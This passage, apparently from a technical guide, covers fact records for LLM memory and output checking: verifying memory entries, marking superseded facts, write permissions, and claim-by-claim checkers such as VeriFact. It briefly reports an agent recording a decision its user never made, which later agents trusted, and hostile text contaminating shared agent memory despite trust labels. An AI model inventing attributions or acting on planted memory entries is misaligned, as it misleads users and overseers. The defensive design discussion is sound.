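Liu and Zhao give reason to doubt how well a truth check can filter entries. They took 400 entries that memory systems had written and were able to determine whether the earlier conversation adequately supported 391 of them. It did not for 78, or 20%. Three open-weight models then decided which entries to admit. Depending on the model and the method, they admitted 59% to 90% of the unsupported entries and rejected 3% to 16% of the supported ones. Even the strictest combination of model and method would have reduced the share of unsupported entries in the record only from 20% to about 14%. A stronger model might do better, but a developer should measure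 its performance before relying on it.

Some entries appear unsupported only because the system cited too little evidence for them. In the two collections that Liu and Zhao used, the cited passages failed to support 42.5% and 51.0% of the entries, but a wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of those entries. A test that looks only at the cited passages can therefore reject many true entries. The wider search fixed most of these mistakes, but with two of the three models it also let more unsupported entries through.

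Checking each claim in an entry separately can miss unsupported links between the claims. For example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence for the move, the job and the link between them. Qwen3 detected only 16.5% of unsupported links when it checked claims separately, compared with 60.8% when it judged whole entries. Gemma 4 detected none with separate claims and 93.7% with whole entries. Adding more checks can also make a model reject valid entries. When the researchers asked Gemma 4 to confirm four further details, all of them true, it accepted only 2.6% of valid entries, compared with 93.3% without those extra checks.

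The test can run in both directions to find omissions as well as inventions. Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026), in *Memory Canonicalization*, propose that the source should entail every entry and that the entries together should entail every claim in the source. Their system also spells out conditions and dates, and keeps the original text. In a pilot with 172 invented memories, the clearer wording raised three models' agreement on the facts only from 0.730 to 0.739 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The pilot did not measure whether the answers were correct, so the value of the two-way test is still unknown.

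None of these tests can detect an error in the source, because an entry that faithfully copies a false statement will pass. Comparing new material with existing entries can reveal some of these errors. In *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, the researchers planted 50 errors in guidelines for treating high blood pressure. MOSAIC found 33 of them, while six other memory systems found at most seven each. The other six ran on GPT-4o, an older model, so the comparison is uneven. Most of the errors MOSAIC missed were contradictions between entries too far apart in its network for the search to connect.

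A system that later rewrites its entries needs to test them again. Liu and Zhao followed entries through repeated rounds of rewriting by Gemma 4. The share with the wrong degree of certainty, such as a plan recorded as something already done, rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by the fourth round. Timing errors rose from 8.4% to 69.7%. The set of entries also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. *CoEM* guards against these errors by requiring each rewritten entry to pass the same test against the original passage as a new one. If that passage is no longer available, the system can only keep the old entry unchanged or delete it.

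## Storing entries and replacing outdated ones

Facts can change after a system has recorded them. Suppose an amendment to the retailer's contract cuts the return period from 30 days to 14 for parcels delivered from 1 July 2026, and an employee enters the change on 3 July. A fixed record can reflect the change if the employee adds a second entry and marks the first as superseded, without altering the first entry's value or source.

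### The fields of an entry

After the change, the record would contain these two entries:

```
              entry 1                   entry 2
subject:      customer returns          customer returns
relation:     time limit                time limit
value:        30 days                   14 days
source:       contract, clause 7        amendment, clause 2
valid from:   1 January 2025            1 July 2026
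valid until:  30 June 2026              (open)
written:      6 January 2025            3 July 2026
author:       contracts desk            contracts desk
status:       superseded by entry 2     current
```

The checker still needs the old entry. A customer whose parcel arrived on 28 June has 30 days to return it, so on 10 July the checker must apply entry 1 to that parcel and entry 2 to one delivered on 2 July. If the employee had overwritten the 30 with a 14, the checker would reject a correct answer about the June parcel. An entry that was wrong from the start, such as a 60 copied from the clause on defects, needs a different status, because it was never valid and any conclusions based on it may also be wrong.

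The date of writing matters when someone investigates a past error. On 2 July the chatbot could have told a customer with a new parcel that the limit was 30 days, and the checker would have passed the reply because entry 2 did not exist yet. With both kinds of date, an investigator can tell which rule applied that day and which rule the record contained. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial memory service that stores four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created the entry and when the system marked the entry as expired. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a similar set of dates for questions about a past moment.

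### Finding the right entry

A program can look up an entry by an exact key or search for text with a similar meaning. In Zahn and Chana's system, a small language model turns a question into a subject and a relation. The program standardises the two names and hashes them into a code that is always the same for the same input, and the database returns the entry stored under that code. A question costs about $0.002 however many facts the database contains, compared with $0.57 for putting 7,000 facts into the working context.

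Similarity search converts the question and every entry into lists of numbers and returns the entries whose numbers are closest. It is unreliable when entries differ in only one detail. In one of Zahn and Chana's examples, three sentences report how strongly the cancer drug erlotinib inhibits the same protein, but each gives a different trial and value. On a set of 40 documents made up of ten groups of four near-copies, the top result was right only 20% of the time, and random choice within a group would have done about as well. Matching on keys found the right document every time.

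A key can separate such entries only if it includes the detail that distinguishes them. The three erlotinib sentences share a drug and a measurement, so their keys must also include the trial. If the retailer's return period varied by product group, the key "customer returns; time limit" would also need to include the group.

Exact keys also fail when the model that reads the question picks the wrong name for the relation. With unusual phrasing, such as "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" where the record used "Ki for EGFR inhibition", 20% of look-ups failed. This kind of failure is safer for a checker because a missed key returns nothing and leads to the verdict "not addressed". A similarity search may instead return the neighbouring entry, which can lead to a confident wrong verdict.

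Zahn and Chana search by similarity first and switch to keys when the top results are too similar to one another. The average similarity among those results, where 1 means identical, was 0.90 for the confusable documents and 0.47 for an ordinary scientific collection. A threshold of 0.85 separated the two, but real records will contain cases in between.

### Three ways to handle a changed fact

Memory products differ in what they do with the old value when a fact changes. An example from Mem0, one of the products in the HaluMem tests, is a user who moves from New York to San Francisco.

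An append-only list would keep both cities without showing which is current. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes the original Mem0 system, in which a language model compared each new fact with the ten most similar entries. The model then added the fact, updated an existing entry, deleted an entry that the fact contradicted, or did nothing. This would normally remove New York. A variant that stored facts as a network marked the old relation as invalid instead.

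Mem0 has since abandoned overwriting. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key information and deletions removed facts that later mattered. The new version only adds entries, and its search is meant to rank the current city higher. Zep also keeps both cities, but it marks the New York entry as valid only until the San Francisco entry takes effect. It links both entries to the messages they came from. Zep's *Context Graph overview* shows that the service still tracks sources and changes over time.

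| Design | Entries after the move | How the system identifies the current city |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only list | both | it doesn't |
| Mem0, 2025 | San Francisco | only one city is left |
| Mem0, 2026 | both | search ranking |
| Zep | both | New York has an end date |

Mem0's scores give some support for keeping old values. On questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, its score rose from 79.5 to 93.6. But the company rebuilt its search at the same time as it changed storage, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from storage. The new version still handles conflicts poorly. On BEAM, a test with histories of one million and ten million tokens, it scored 65.0 and 75.0 respectively on updated facts, but only 35.7 and 32.5 on resolving contradictions.

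Zep's explicit end dates suit checking better than Mem0's ranking, because a checker has to establish which entry applies and a ranking provides only a best guess. According to Mem0's documentation, the results also don't show the time signals behind the ranking as separate fields, so a checker built on top of the service can't inspect them.

Zep uses a language model to decide which facts contradict each other, and in the HaluMem tests it made fewer than half of the required updates. It also gives priority to newer information, so a careless later remark could cause it to mark a correct entry as no longer valid. For relations that can have only one value at a time, a program can find conflicts without a model by looking for current entries with the same key and different values. Someone has to specify which relations those are, since a customer has one date of birth but may have two delivery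 addresses.

### When an outdated record is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of leaving outdated entries active. The agent, a simple program, had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. When a tool worked, the agent stored it under a key made from the task type, domain and input type. For 40 of the tasks, a phase called full reversal, the correct tool changed without notice. The table gives the share of those 40 tasks the agent completed, averaged over 50 runs, in a simulation and in a version that processed real files.

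| Memory | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Newest success replaces the old entry | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| None | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| TEPA | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Without a memory, the agent used its default choices, which were right almost a third of the time. With the append-only list, it kept retrieving the entry for the old tool, because that entry still matched the task perfectly. Replacing old entries with newer ones didn't help either, because this version wrote an entry only after a success. The agent kept following the outdated entry and using the tool that failed, so it seldom had the success needed to replace that entry.

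TEPA, the system that Zhou and colleagues propose, also learns from failures. Each entry has a count *s* of results that support it and a count *f* of results that conflict with it, from which the system estimates how likely the entry is to be valid:

```
q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)
```

The system revokes an entry when *q* drops below 0.3 after at least five results, or when the recent success rate drops below 0.34 with at least three results. The second rule is needed for entries with a long history, because after 20 successes *q* would not fall below 0.3 until the 49th failure. Revoked entries move to an archive where people can inspect them, and the system can restore them if the old tool starts working again.

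Zhou and colleagues also derive a condition for when an append-only memory does more harm than good. Let *ξ* be the probability that the system retrieves an outdated entry, *η* the probability that the agent then follows it, and *b* the improvement in accuracy that the memory's valid entries bring. The memory is worse than none if

```
ξ × η > b
```

If outdated entries turn up for 30% of questions and the agent follows them 80% of the time, they cause 24 errors per 100 questions. The rest of the memory would have to prevent at least 24 errors to make up for that.

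The size of the effect in these tests is weak evidence about language models, because the tests didn't use any. A model might respond to the old tool's failure by trying another. Removing outdated entries can't fully explain TEPA's score of 0.950, since a comparison system that cleared its memory at exactly the right moment scored 0.812. In a separate test, a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered questions about facts that the text explicitly updated. The append-only memory scored 0.583, while TEPA and simply replacing the old value both scored 0.890. Counting successes and failures is therefore useful mainly when nobody announces the change. The retailer's amendment is an announced change, so marking entry 1 as superseded is enough.

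Replacing outdated entries depends on consistent keys. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys, TEPA's score during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. Schema drift can cause the same problem. If an entry were stored under `return_period` and its replacement under `time_limit`, both would stay current.

An outdated entry in a record used for checking is as harmful as one that was wrong from the start. If the employee forgot to enter the amendment, the checker would reject a correct answer of 14 days.

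Many facts change in another system without anyone updating the record. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, recalls an agent that reported a vendor approval as pending a week after Bronsdon had cleared it. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* describes a project, Atlas, whose target date moves from 15 December to 18 November in the planning system while the agent's memory still contains the old date. Microsoft recommends storing the user's preferences but looking up the date in the planning system each time. A record's entry for such a fact could name the system to query instead of giving a value, or it could expire after a set period.

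### Who may write to the record

Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes an entry that was false from the start. Ward runs a group of AI agents that save notes for one another in a shared store. While reading one agent's reasoning, Ward saw a line saying, in effect, that "Phil" had decided on a certain approach. Ward had never made that decision and wanted the opposite. The agent couldn't tell where the line came from, and Ward believes an earlier agent had written it. Agents that read it later did not question it because it carried Ward's name.

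This is one person's recollection, and Ward noticed the error only by chance, while reading along. But the same error could happen in any store where the model fills in the source of its own entries. The software should fill in the author field from the account that wrote the entry. An entry with "author: agent 12" and "source: Phil" would at least have shown that it was an agent's report of Ward's decision.

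A stricter rule would have kept the entry out. Khedar, Eshita and colleagues (2026), in *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, generate artificial customer-service conversations at PayPal for training agents. A language model plays the part of the payment system and other tools, and it might invent a transaction that every later turn then builds on. To prevent this, another model maintains a list of the facts that are true in the simulated world, under this rule:

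```
A fact may be in the state at step t only if
  it was in the initial state, or
  a tool call with write authority created it at or before step t.
```

For Ward's agents, the rule would mean that a decision by Ward could enter the record only through a tool that Ward alone could use. At the retailer, the initial state would contain the contract terms, and only the contracts desk could change them. The payment system could add "refund issued" after a successful refund. Nothing the customer or the support model typed would be enough to create either entry.

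Khedar and colleagues enforce the rule by instructing the model that maintains the state, but that model can fail to follow the instructions. They report a score of 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool calls and results, across 49,331 conversations. A language model assigned that score by judging the agent's behaviour, so the score doesn't measure how often the state itself broke the rule. For an operator who needs a guarantee, database permissions are a better way to enforce it.

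In Microsoft's design, an agent that finds a fact worth recording can propose it but not store it. A separate policy layer checks where the fact came from, whom it concerns and whether the writer has the authority to record it. The layer then accepts, rejects or quarantines the fact. It can also let the agent keep the fact for the current session only.

Mem0, by contrast, has since April 2026 stored statements by the agent, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", with the same weight as statements by the user. Its score on LongMemEval for recalling what the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2. Storing these statements helps an agent continue a conversation, but a checker that accepted the flight entry as evidence of a booking would be checking the model against its own words.

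### Labels, permissions and review

One true entry can wrongly replace another if the system doesn't distinguish their purposes. Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days, but an assistant once accepted one after 50 days as a favour. The record of this event is correct, but it shouldn't replace the 30-day rule. MemGuard, a system by Ha and colleagues, labels each new entry as a general fact, an event or an instruction for how to act. It stores the three kinds separately and compares a new entry only with others of the same kind, so an event cannot overwrite a rule.

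MemGuard made about 71% of the required updates on HaluMem, more than the products in the original tests, although its test used a different model and judge. Keeping entries in separate stores slows writing. Ten entries took almost 18 seconds on average, compared with less than 1.5 seconds for each of five commercial systems. In another test, separate stores on their own lowered the share of correct answers from 76.3% to 69.7%, because related facts ended up in different stores. Accuracy rose to 79.4% only after Ha and colleagues added links between related entries and a step that chooses which stores to search.

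These labels describe an entry's function, not whether it can be trusted. If untrusted content can enter a record, so can hostile text, and a false rule would be labelled "instruction" just as a true one would. The main defence is to deny write access to anything that handles untrusted content, as the retailer does with its support chat. Where outside material has to enter the record, each entry also needs a trust label based on its origin.

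A trust label works poorly if it is only a warning for the model to read. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* reports tests at the company Arcade.dev in which a note that stored text came from another agent still left one kind of contamination at 33.3%, down from 88.8%. A program should therefore act on the label, for instance by preventing the checker from using low-trust entries as evidence. The foundation also recommends matching the required level of trust to the use, since an entry good enough to help with an explanation may not be good enough to authorise a change to a live system.

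Human review is slower and best kept for entries that many later checks will use. The reviewer needs to see the proposed entry next to the source passage and the entry it would replace. The old entry should stay current until the reviewer approves the new one. An employee can compare "14 days" with the amendment in a minute. When an entry attributes a decision to a named person, as in Ward's case, that person should confirm it.

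## Checking the claims in an output against the record

Even when the record contains the right entries, the checker has to find those relevant to each statement in an output and interpret them correctly. A one-line reply about a return window needs only one comparison, but a hospital summary can make thirty claims, and a doctor couldn't tell from a single verdict on the whole text which line to correct.

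Most checkers for longer texts follow a procedure from FActScore, a method that Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure the accuracy of model-written biographies. One model splits each biography into atomic claims. A search then finds relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model judges whether they support it. The score is the share of supported claims. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, note that the splitting prompt relied on eight worked examples.

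The procedure is still in use, but its original models are out of date, and so are its scores, which were for biographies written by early versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. For the judging step, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* uses Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a small model trained to check facts, while other researchers prompt a general-purpose model. A later method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

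### A hospital summary, claim by claim

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to hospital summaries, building the record from the patient's notes. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, turns each note into short facts, and a database stores each fact with its time, note type and author type.

One model-written summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct contains the sentence "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure, and intubation means inserting a breathing tube.

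Llama splits the summary into atomic claims, one of which gives septic shock as the reason for the intubation. The system searches the stored facts by meaning and by shared words, merges the results, and has another model rank them by relevance. Up to 50 facts then go to Llama, which now acts as the judge. For this claim, the evidence and verdict include:

```
claim:    The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock.
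fact:     The patient was intubated for the procedure. (nursing note)
fact:     The patient was extubated shortly after return to MICU. (nursing note)
verdict:  not supported
```

MICU is the medical intensive care unit, and the procedure was presumably the one that drained the bile duct. The notes therefore give a different reason for the breathing tube. VeriFact flagged no error in the part of the sentence about vasopressors, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would have hidden either the error or the correct part.

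Of the 30 claims in the summary, VeriFact labelled 27 supported, two not supported and one, about vomiting, not addressed. The second unsupported claim was that the man had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The judge's stated reason was that it did not appear in the retrieved facts. By Chung and colleagues' definitions, the verdict should have been "not addressed", because "not supported" means that the notes contradict the claim or support only part of it. The difference affects what a doctor does next, because a contradicted claim needs correcting, but an unaddressed one may be either invented or true but unrecorded.

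VeriFact reports the share of claims with each verdict and lets the user decide whether to accept the text. A stricter rule would pass a text only if every claim in it is supported. That works for a sentence with two or three claims, but it would reject many correct longer texts. If a checker wrongly rejected 2% of true claims and its errors were independent, it would flag about 45% of fully correct summaries with 30 claims each.

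Software can also try to repair the claims a checker rejects. The system in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* rewrites each claim it judges false and checks it again, for up to three rounds. It then rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected claims. Each repeated check is another chance for the system to accept a wrong claim. The final rewrite is not checked, so an error introduced there would reach the reader. Checking the finished text would reduce that risk.

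### How VeriFact compares with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from a Boston hospital's intensive care records. Each patient had two summaries, one by a clinician and one by Llama. The researchers split both summaries into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians compared each statement with the notes, and the majority verdict became the reference label. Other clinicians settled the 478 cases where all three disagreed. The initial labelling took 1,618 hours.

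| Statements | VeriFact's best agreement with the reference labels | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, atomic claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Model-written, sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Clinician-written, atomic claims | about 65% | 73.3% |
| Clinician-written, sentences | about 67% | 66.6% |

On model-written text, VeriFact scored eight points higher than clinicians on sentences and level with them on atomic claims. The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% with clinicians' 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but the first figure is for sentences and the second is for atomic claims.

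Even the comparison within each row favours VeriFact, because it sets VeriFact's agreement with a majority against one clinician's agreement with another. Individual judgements vary more than majority verdicts. Let *u* be the share of statements on which all three clinicians agreed and *s* the share on which they split two to one. Ignoring the rare three-way disagreements,

```
agreement between two clinicians           = u + s/3
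agreement of a clinician with the majority = u + 2s/3
```

For model-written atomic claims, 88.5% agreement between clinicians means *u* is about 83% and *s* about 17%. The average clinician would then agree with the majority on about 94% of claims, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For sentences, the clinician's figure would be about 92%, almost the same as VeriFact's. These estimates favour the clinicians somewhat because each clinician's vote helps form the majority. VeriFact probably matches a typical clinician on sentences, but the data don't show that it is better.

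High agreement is also easier to reach when most claims are true. On a summary like the one above, a checker that approved everything would have matched 27 of VeriFact's 30 verdicts without catching any errors.

The clinicians often disagreed about errors. At least one of them chose "not supported" for 3,402 statements, and on these the agreement between clinicians was only 31% to 34%. This is partly because selecting statements with a rare verdict tends to pick out two-to-one splits, in which only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, so the figure falls near one third. Still, the number of three-way disagreements implies that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for fewer than a tenth of these statements. The reference labels are therefore least reliable for unsupported claims, which are the ones a checker most needs to catch.

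VeriFact did much worse on summaries written by clinicians. The clinicians had talked to patients and seen notes from other departments that the test data lacked, so VeriFact could not confirm many of their statements from the record. It often labelled these statements "not supported" when the clinicians reviewing them had chosen "not addressed". When Chung and colleagues merged the two verdicts, agreement rose to about 79%. They expect a similar problem when a doctor edits a model's draft and adds something the record doesn't yet contain.

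The same model, Llama, wrote the test summaries, split them into claims, extracted the facts from the notes and judged the claims, using different prompts. If it misread an abbreviation in a note while writing a summary, it could make the same mistake while extracting the fact. The wrong claim would then match the extracted fact and be judged correct.

The journal version, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025, partly addresses this by testing other judges. *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) lists models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families alongside Llama, and the final dataset has 13,070 statements. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports a new best agreement of 93.2%. Llama still wrote the summaries and split them into atomic claims, so a different judge removes only some of the opportunities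 for a shared error.

### Finding enough evidence

A judge can reject a true claim because the search missed the entry that supports it. In VeriFact, the number of retrieved facts affected the results more than any other setting Chung and colleagues varied. With the two negative verdicts merged, one of the best versions agreed with the reference labels on 72.1% of model-written atomic claims when the judge received five facts, 78.2% with ten, 86.0% with 25 and 89.3% with 50. Agreement was still rising at 50 facts, the most their hardware allowed.

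Searching only the notes from the current hospital stay lowered the last figure to 84.1%, probably because some of the patient's history was in older notes. But older notes can contain outdated facts, which the judge may treat as current. Each fact was shown to the judge with its time, but ordering the facts by time instead of relevance made little difference to the best scores. Marking superseded entries in the record could keep outdated facts out of the search.

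*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) raises this problem of outdated notes and adds that VeriFact cannot identify which facts matter most. In its method, clinicians first list the key facts for a patient, and several language models then vote on whether the summary includes each one. This can reveal omissions, which VeriFact cannot do because it checks only what the summary contains. However, clinicians have to write a list for each patient.

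The models' votes matched those of a seven-physician panel with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Checking whether a summary includes a given fact is a narrower task than VeriFact's, so the result doesn't show that the voting models would be better at finding false claims.

### When splitting helps and when it harms

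Splitting exposed the wrong reason for the intubation, but it can also create errors. One summary in the VeriFact data listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions for which there was no evidence. Llama wrongly combined the two lists into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot detect. The original sentence was vague about which test ruled out which condition, but it did not make this claim.

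Checking whole sentences also causes problems. Almost 20% of the sentences from clinician-written summaries were instructions, questions, fragments or statements too vague to judge. After Llama rewrote the text as atomic claims, the share fell to 0.4%.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, investigated why splitting claims improves some checkers and not others. They collected 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 parts. Three annotators labelled the parts true, false or unverified. For each label, they marked the supporting passages in news articles published within two days of the event. Each part had one annotator, except for 300 that more than one annotator labelled to test agreement.

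A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each complete rumour was true or false. The test left out rumours that remained unverified. In some versions, the model received the parts with their correct labels. In others, it got no labels or labels predicted by a model. The evidence was either the full set of articles, repeated for each part, or only the passages marked for that part. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the scores for true and false rumours. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

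| Input to the model | All evidence for each part | Separate evidence for each part |
|---|---|---|
| Parts with correct labels | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| Parts with labels predicted by Qwen | 0.434 | 0.596 |

Without splitting, the score was 0.564. Splitting helped most when each part had its own evidence and a correct label. But a system in use has to predict the labels itself, and separate evidence without labels scored lower than no splitting. The scores with predicted labels come from a smaller test set, so they are best compared with each other. On that set, separate evidence limited the damage from wrong labels, while repeating all the evidence made it much worse.

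Two other collections of claims, MMM-Fact and COVID-Fact, had no separate evidence or labels for the parts of each claim. Splitting claims lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.688 on MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, and made no clear difference on COVID-Fact (0.737 and 0.725).

VeriFact already searches for evidence separately for each claim, as these results suggest a system should. Its improvement with 50 facts is consistent with them, because the search selects a different 50 for each claim. In the rumour experiment, people had selected the passages, so probably nothing relevant was missing. An automatic search can miss relevant evidence, so it may need to return more material than the judge will use.

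### Abstaining and guessing

Akhter and colleagues also conclude that a judge spreads less error by abstaining than by guessing. In their comparison, a smaller network trained for the task labelled 35.0% of the parts "unverified", and Qwen labelled 15.8% that way. On parts that had a definite answer, the two were about equally accurate when they chose true or false, at 62.5% for the network and 64.6% for Qwen.

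With separate evidence, the network's labels led to a score of 0.584 on complete rumours, compared with 0.596 for Qwen's, so the judge that abstained more did not produce better final verdicts. The support for the conclusion is indirect. The network was clearly worse at labelling the parts, with a macro-F1 of 45.8% against Qwen's 56.9%, yet using its labels barely lowered the final score. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the network's final score varied widely between runs.

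Abstaining also had a drawback, because the network identified only 3.9% of the false parts, compared with 31.4% for Qwen. In a system that lets unaddressed claims through, such a judge would catch almost no false claims. Abstaining is useful when it triggers a further check, such as a wider search or a question to an employee. If the verdict on a refund deadline is uncertain, the retailer's chatbot could send the contract clause to a person before answering the customer.

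### How finely to split

Lu and colleagues describe the size of a claim by its atomicity:

```
atomicity = log2(number of facts in the claim)
```

One study found that different judge models work best with claims of different sizes. When given retrieved evidence, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was most confident about claims with a single fact, while a smaller model trained on FActScore data was most confident about claims with four. The study measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities the judge gave to "true" and "false", and this difference closely tracked accuracy across its tests.

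They then trained a small program to decide whether to split a claim further, rewarding it when the judge's confidence rose. On Perplexity claims containing two or four facts, this raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points. On ChatGPT claims, confidence rose with little or no gain in accuracy. In one case, with four facts per claim and retrieved evidence, confidence was slightly higher than with FActScore's prompt (0.644 versus 0.616), but accuracy was far lower (65.2% versus 84.4%). A developer who tunes the splitting step therefore needs correct labels to test against, because higher confidence can accompany lower accuracy.

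*Distill and Align* compared ways of splitting text into claims on six sets of chatbot answers. FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, some of them trivial, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", and had a macro-F1 of 65.5%. VeriScore's prompt, run on the same Llama model, produced 8.3 claims and scored 69.8%. A version of that model trained for splitting produced 8.1 and scored 71.8%. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 71.1% without such training. Since VeriScore's prompt achieved most of the trained model's improvement over FActScore's prompt, avoiding trivial and repeated claims probably matters more than training a model for splitting.

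Splitting an output into too few claims makes errors harder to find. Lu and colleagues' method produced only 1.7 claims per text in this comparison. Among long Microsoft Copilot answers that contained unsupported information, it identified 8%, while the trained splitter identified 50%. The two methods used different judges, which may explain part of the gap. But a claim that combines several facts also produces a vague search, which may return support for the true facts and nothing about the false one.

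With a fixed record, claims can be sized to match the entries. If the retailer has one entry for each time limit, a claim about one time limit is easy to match. As in extraction, any condition should stay attached to its claim.

### Checking with database queries and logical rules

When the record has a regular structure, a program can do more of the checking. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) checks claims about patients by turning each claim into a database query. For the claim that a patient received a vasodilator, a drug that widens blood vessels, the system first matches the medical terms to standard codes. A language model then writes a query that combines the patient's medication table with a table of general medical knowledge. If the patient received nitroprusside, the query finds it because the second table lists that drug as a vasodilator. The check can still fail if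 the model writes the wrong query, because the database runs the query exactly as written.

Amazon's automated reasoning checks use logical rules instead of tables. A solver can settle a claim by testing whether the claim and its negation are each consistent with the rules and the known facts.

| Claim | Opposite of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | inconsistent | the claim follows from the rules |
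| inconsistent | consistent | the rules contradict the claim |
| consistent | consistent | the known facts don't settle the claim |
| inconsistent | inconsistent | the rules and known facts conflict |

In the retailer's example, the claim that a customer can return a parcel after 45 days is inconsistent with the rules and its opposite is consistent, so the rules contradict the reply. If the customer hasn't given a delivery date, both the claim and its opposite are consistent with the rules. The bottom row covers conflicts between the rules themselves. If one rule allows returns within 30 days for all goods and another allows only 14 days for electronics, then under those rules a phone delivered 20 days ago is both returnable and not returnable.

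The solver gives a stronger guarantee than a language model's judgement, which may be wrong on the next example even after 1,000 correct ones. If the rules and their translation into logical variables are correct, the solver's verdict is correct for any number of days, including cases nobody tested.

The guarantee doesn't cover the translation. Suppose a customer writes, "The courier left my parcel at the depot 45 days ago, and I picked it up 20 days ago." The translation must set `daysSinceDelivery` to 45 or 20, and the right choice depends on what the contract means by delivery. The solver rejects the return if the value is 45 and allows it if the value is 20. Both results are logically sound. Amazon's confidence score may not reveal a wrong choice, because all the translating models may make the same one. A rule extracted wrongly from the contract would likewise lead to a sound proof of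 a wrong answer.

Rules work well for claims about deadlines, amounts and eligibility, which depend on a few clear conditions. They are much harder to write for claims such as "the patient's condition improved", which require a judgement based on many notes. A system that handles both kinds of claim could send each one to a suitable checker.

### The accuracy of current checkers

Published results vary too much in their measures and material for a ranking, but they give an idea of the range.

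| Checker | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact, 2025 preprint | sentences from model-written hospital summaries | 92.7% agreement with clinicians' majority verdict |
| VeriFact, 2025 preprint | atomic claims from the same summaries | 88.8% agreement with clinicians' majority verdict |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B with a trained splitter, 2026 | six sets of chatbot answers | 71.4% balanced accuracy |
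| Qwen3-14B, 2026 | parts of Twitter rumours | 56.9% macro-F1 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts the checker passes and the share of unsupported texts it catches. A checker that approved everything would score 50% no matter how few errors the texts contained, so this measure is harder to inflate than simple agreement.

The checker's scores varied widely around the 71.4% average. It scored 81.7% on single sentences from ChatGPT but only 55.5% on the long Copilot answers, where it passed 61% of the supported answers and caught 50% of the unsupported ones. The evidence for those answers came from web searches. A well-kept record should make checking easier, but the checker would still have more chances to make mistakes on long outputs.

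The number of flagged texts can fall without the checker getting better. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) reports that experts found 97 of 104 generated summaries clinically consistent. That figure measures the quality of the summaries, and it could be the same even if the checker had flagged none of them.

All the models in the table are small or medium-sized open models from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 are probably better judges, but their scores on mathematics or coding don't measure how often they overlook a changed date in a patient's notes. An operator can measure this by adding known errors to a sample of real outputs and having people label the remaining claims. The operator should report the share of wrong claims the checker catches separately from the share of correct claims it flags,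 because a single accuracy figure can be high even if the checker misses most errors.

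## Inserting quotations and values directly from the record

A checker can misjudge whether a paraphrase matches the record. For values and quotations, a system can avoid that judgment by having the model write a pointer to an entry in the record. Ordinary software then copies the entry's content into the reply, so the model cannot miscopy 30 days as 60.

Suppose a customer whose parcel arrived on 28 June 2026 asks the retailer how long they have to return it. Entry 1 in the record gives 30 days for parcels delivered by 30 June, and entry 2 gives 14 days for later ones.

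```
model writes:     You can return it within {{ entry_1.value }} of delivery.
software finds:   entry_1.value = 30 days
customer reads:   You can return it within 30 days of delivery.
```

If the model pointed to an entry that didn't exist, the software would have nothing to insert and could withhold the reply. The model might also type "60 days" itself, despite its instructions. The software can guard against this by rejecting any reply about returns in which the model has typed a number.

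The inserted text is exact, but the sentence around it may misuse it.

| Model writes | Customer reads | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Return it within `{{ entry_1.value }}` of ordering | Return it within 30 days of ordering | the period starts at delivery |
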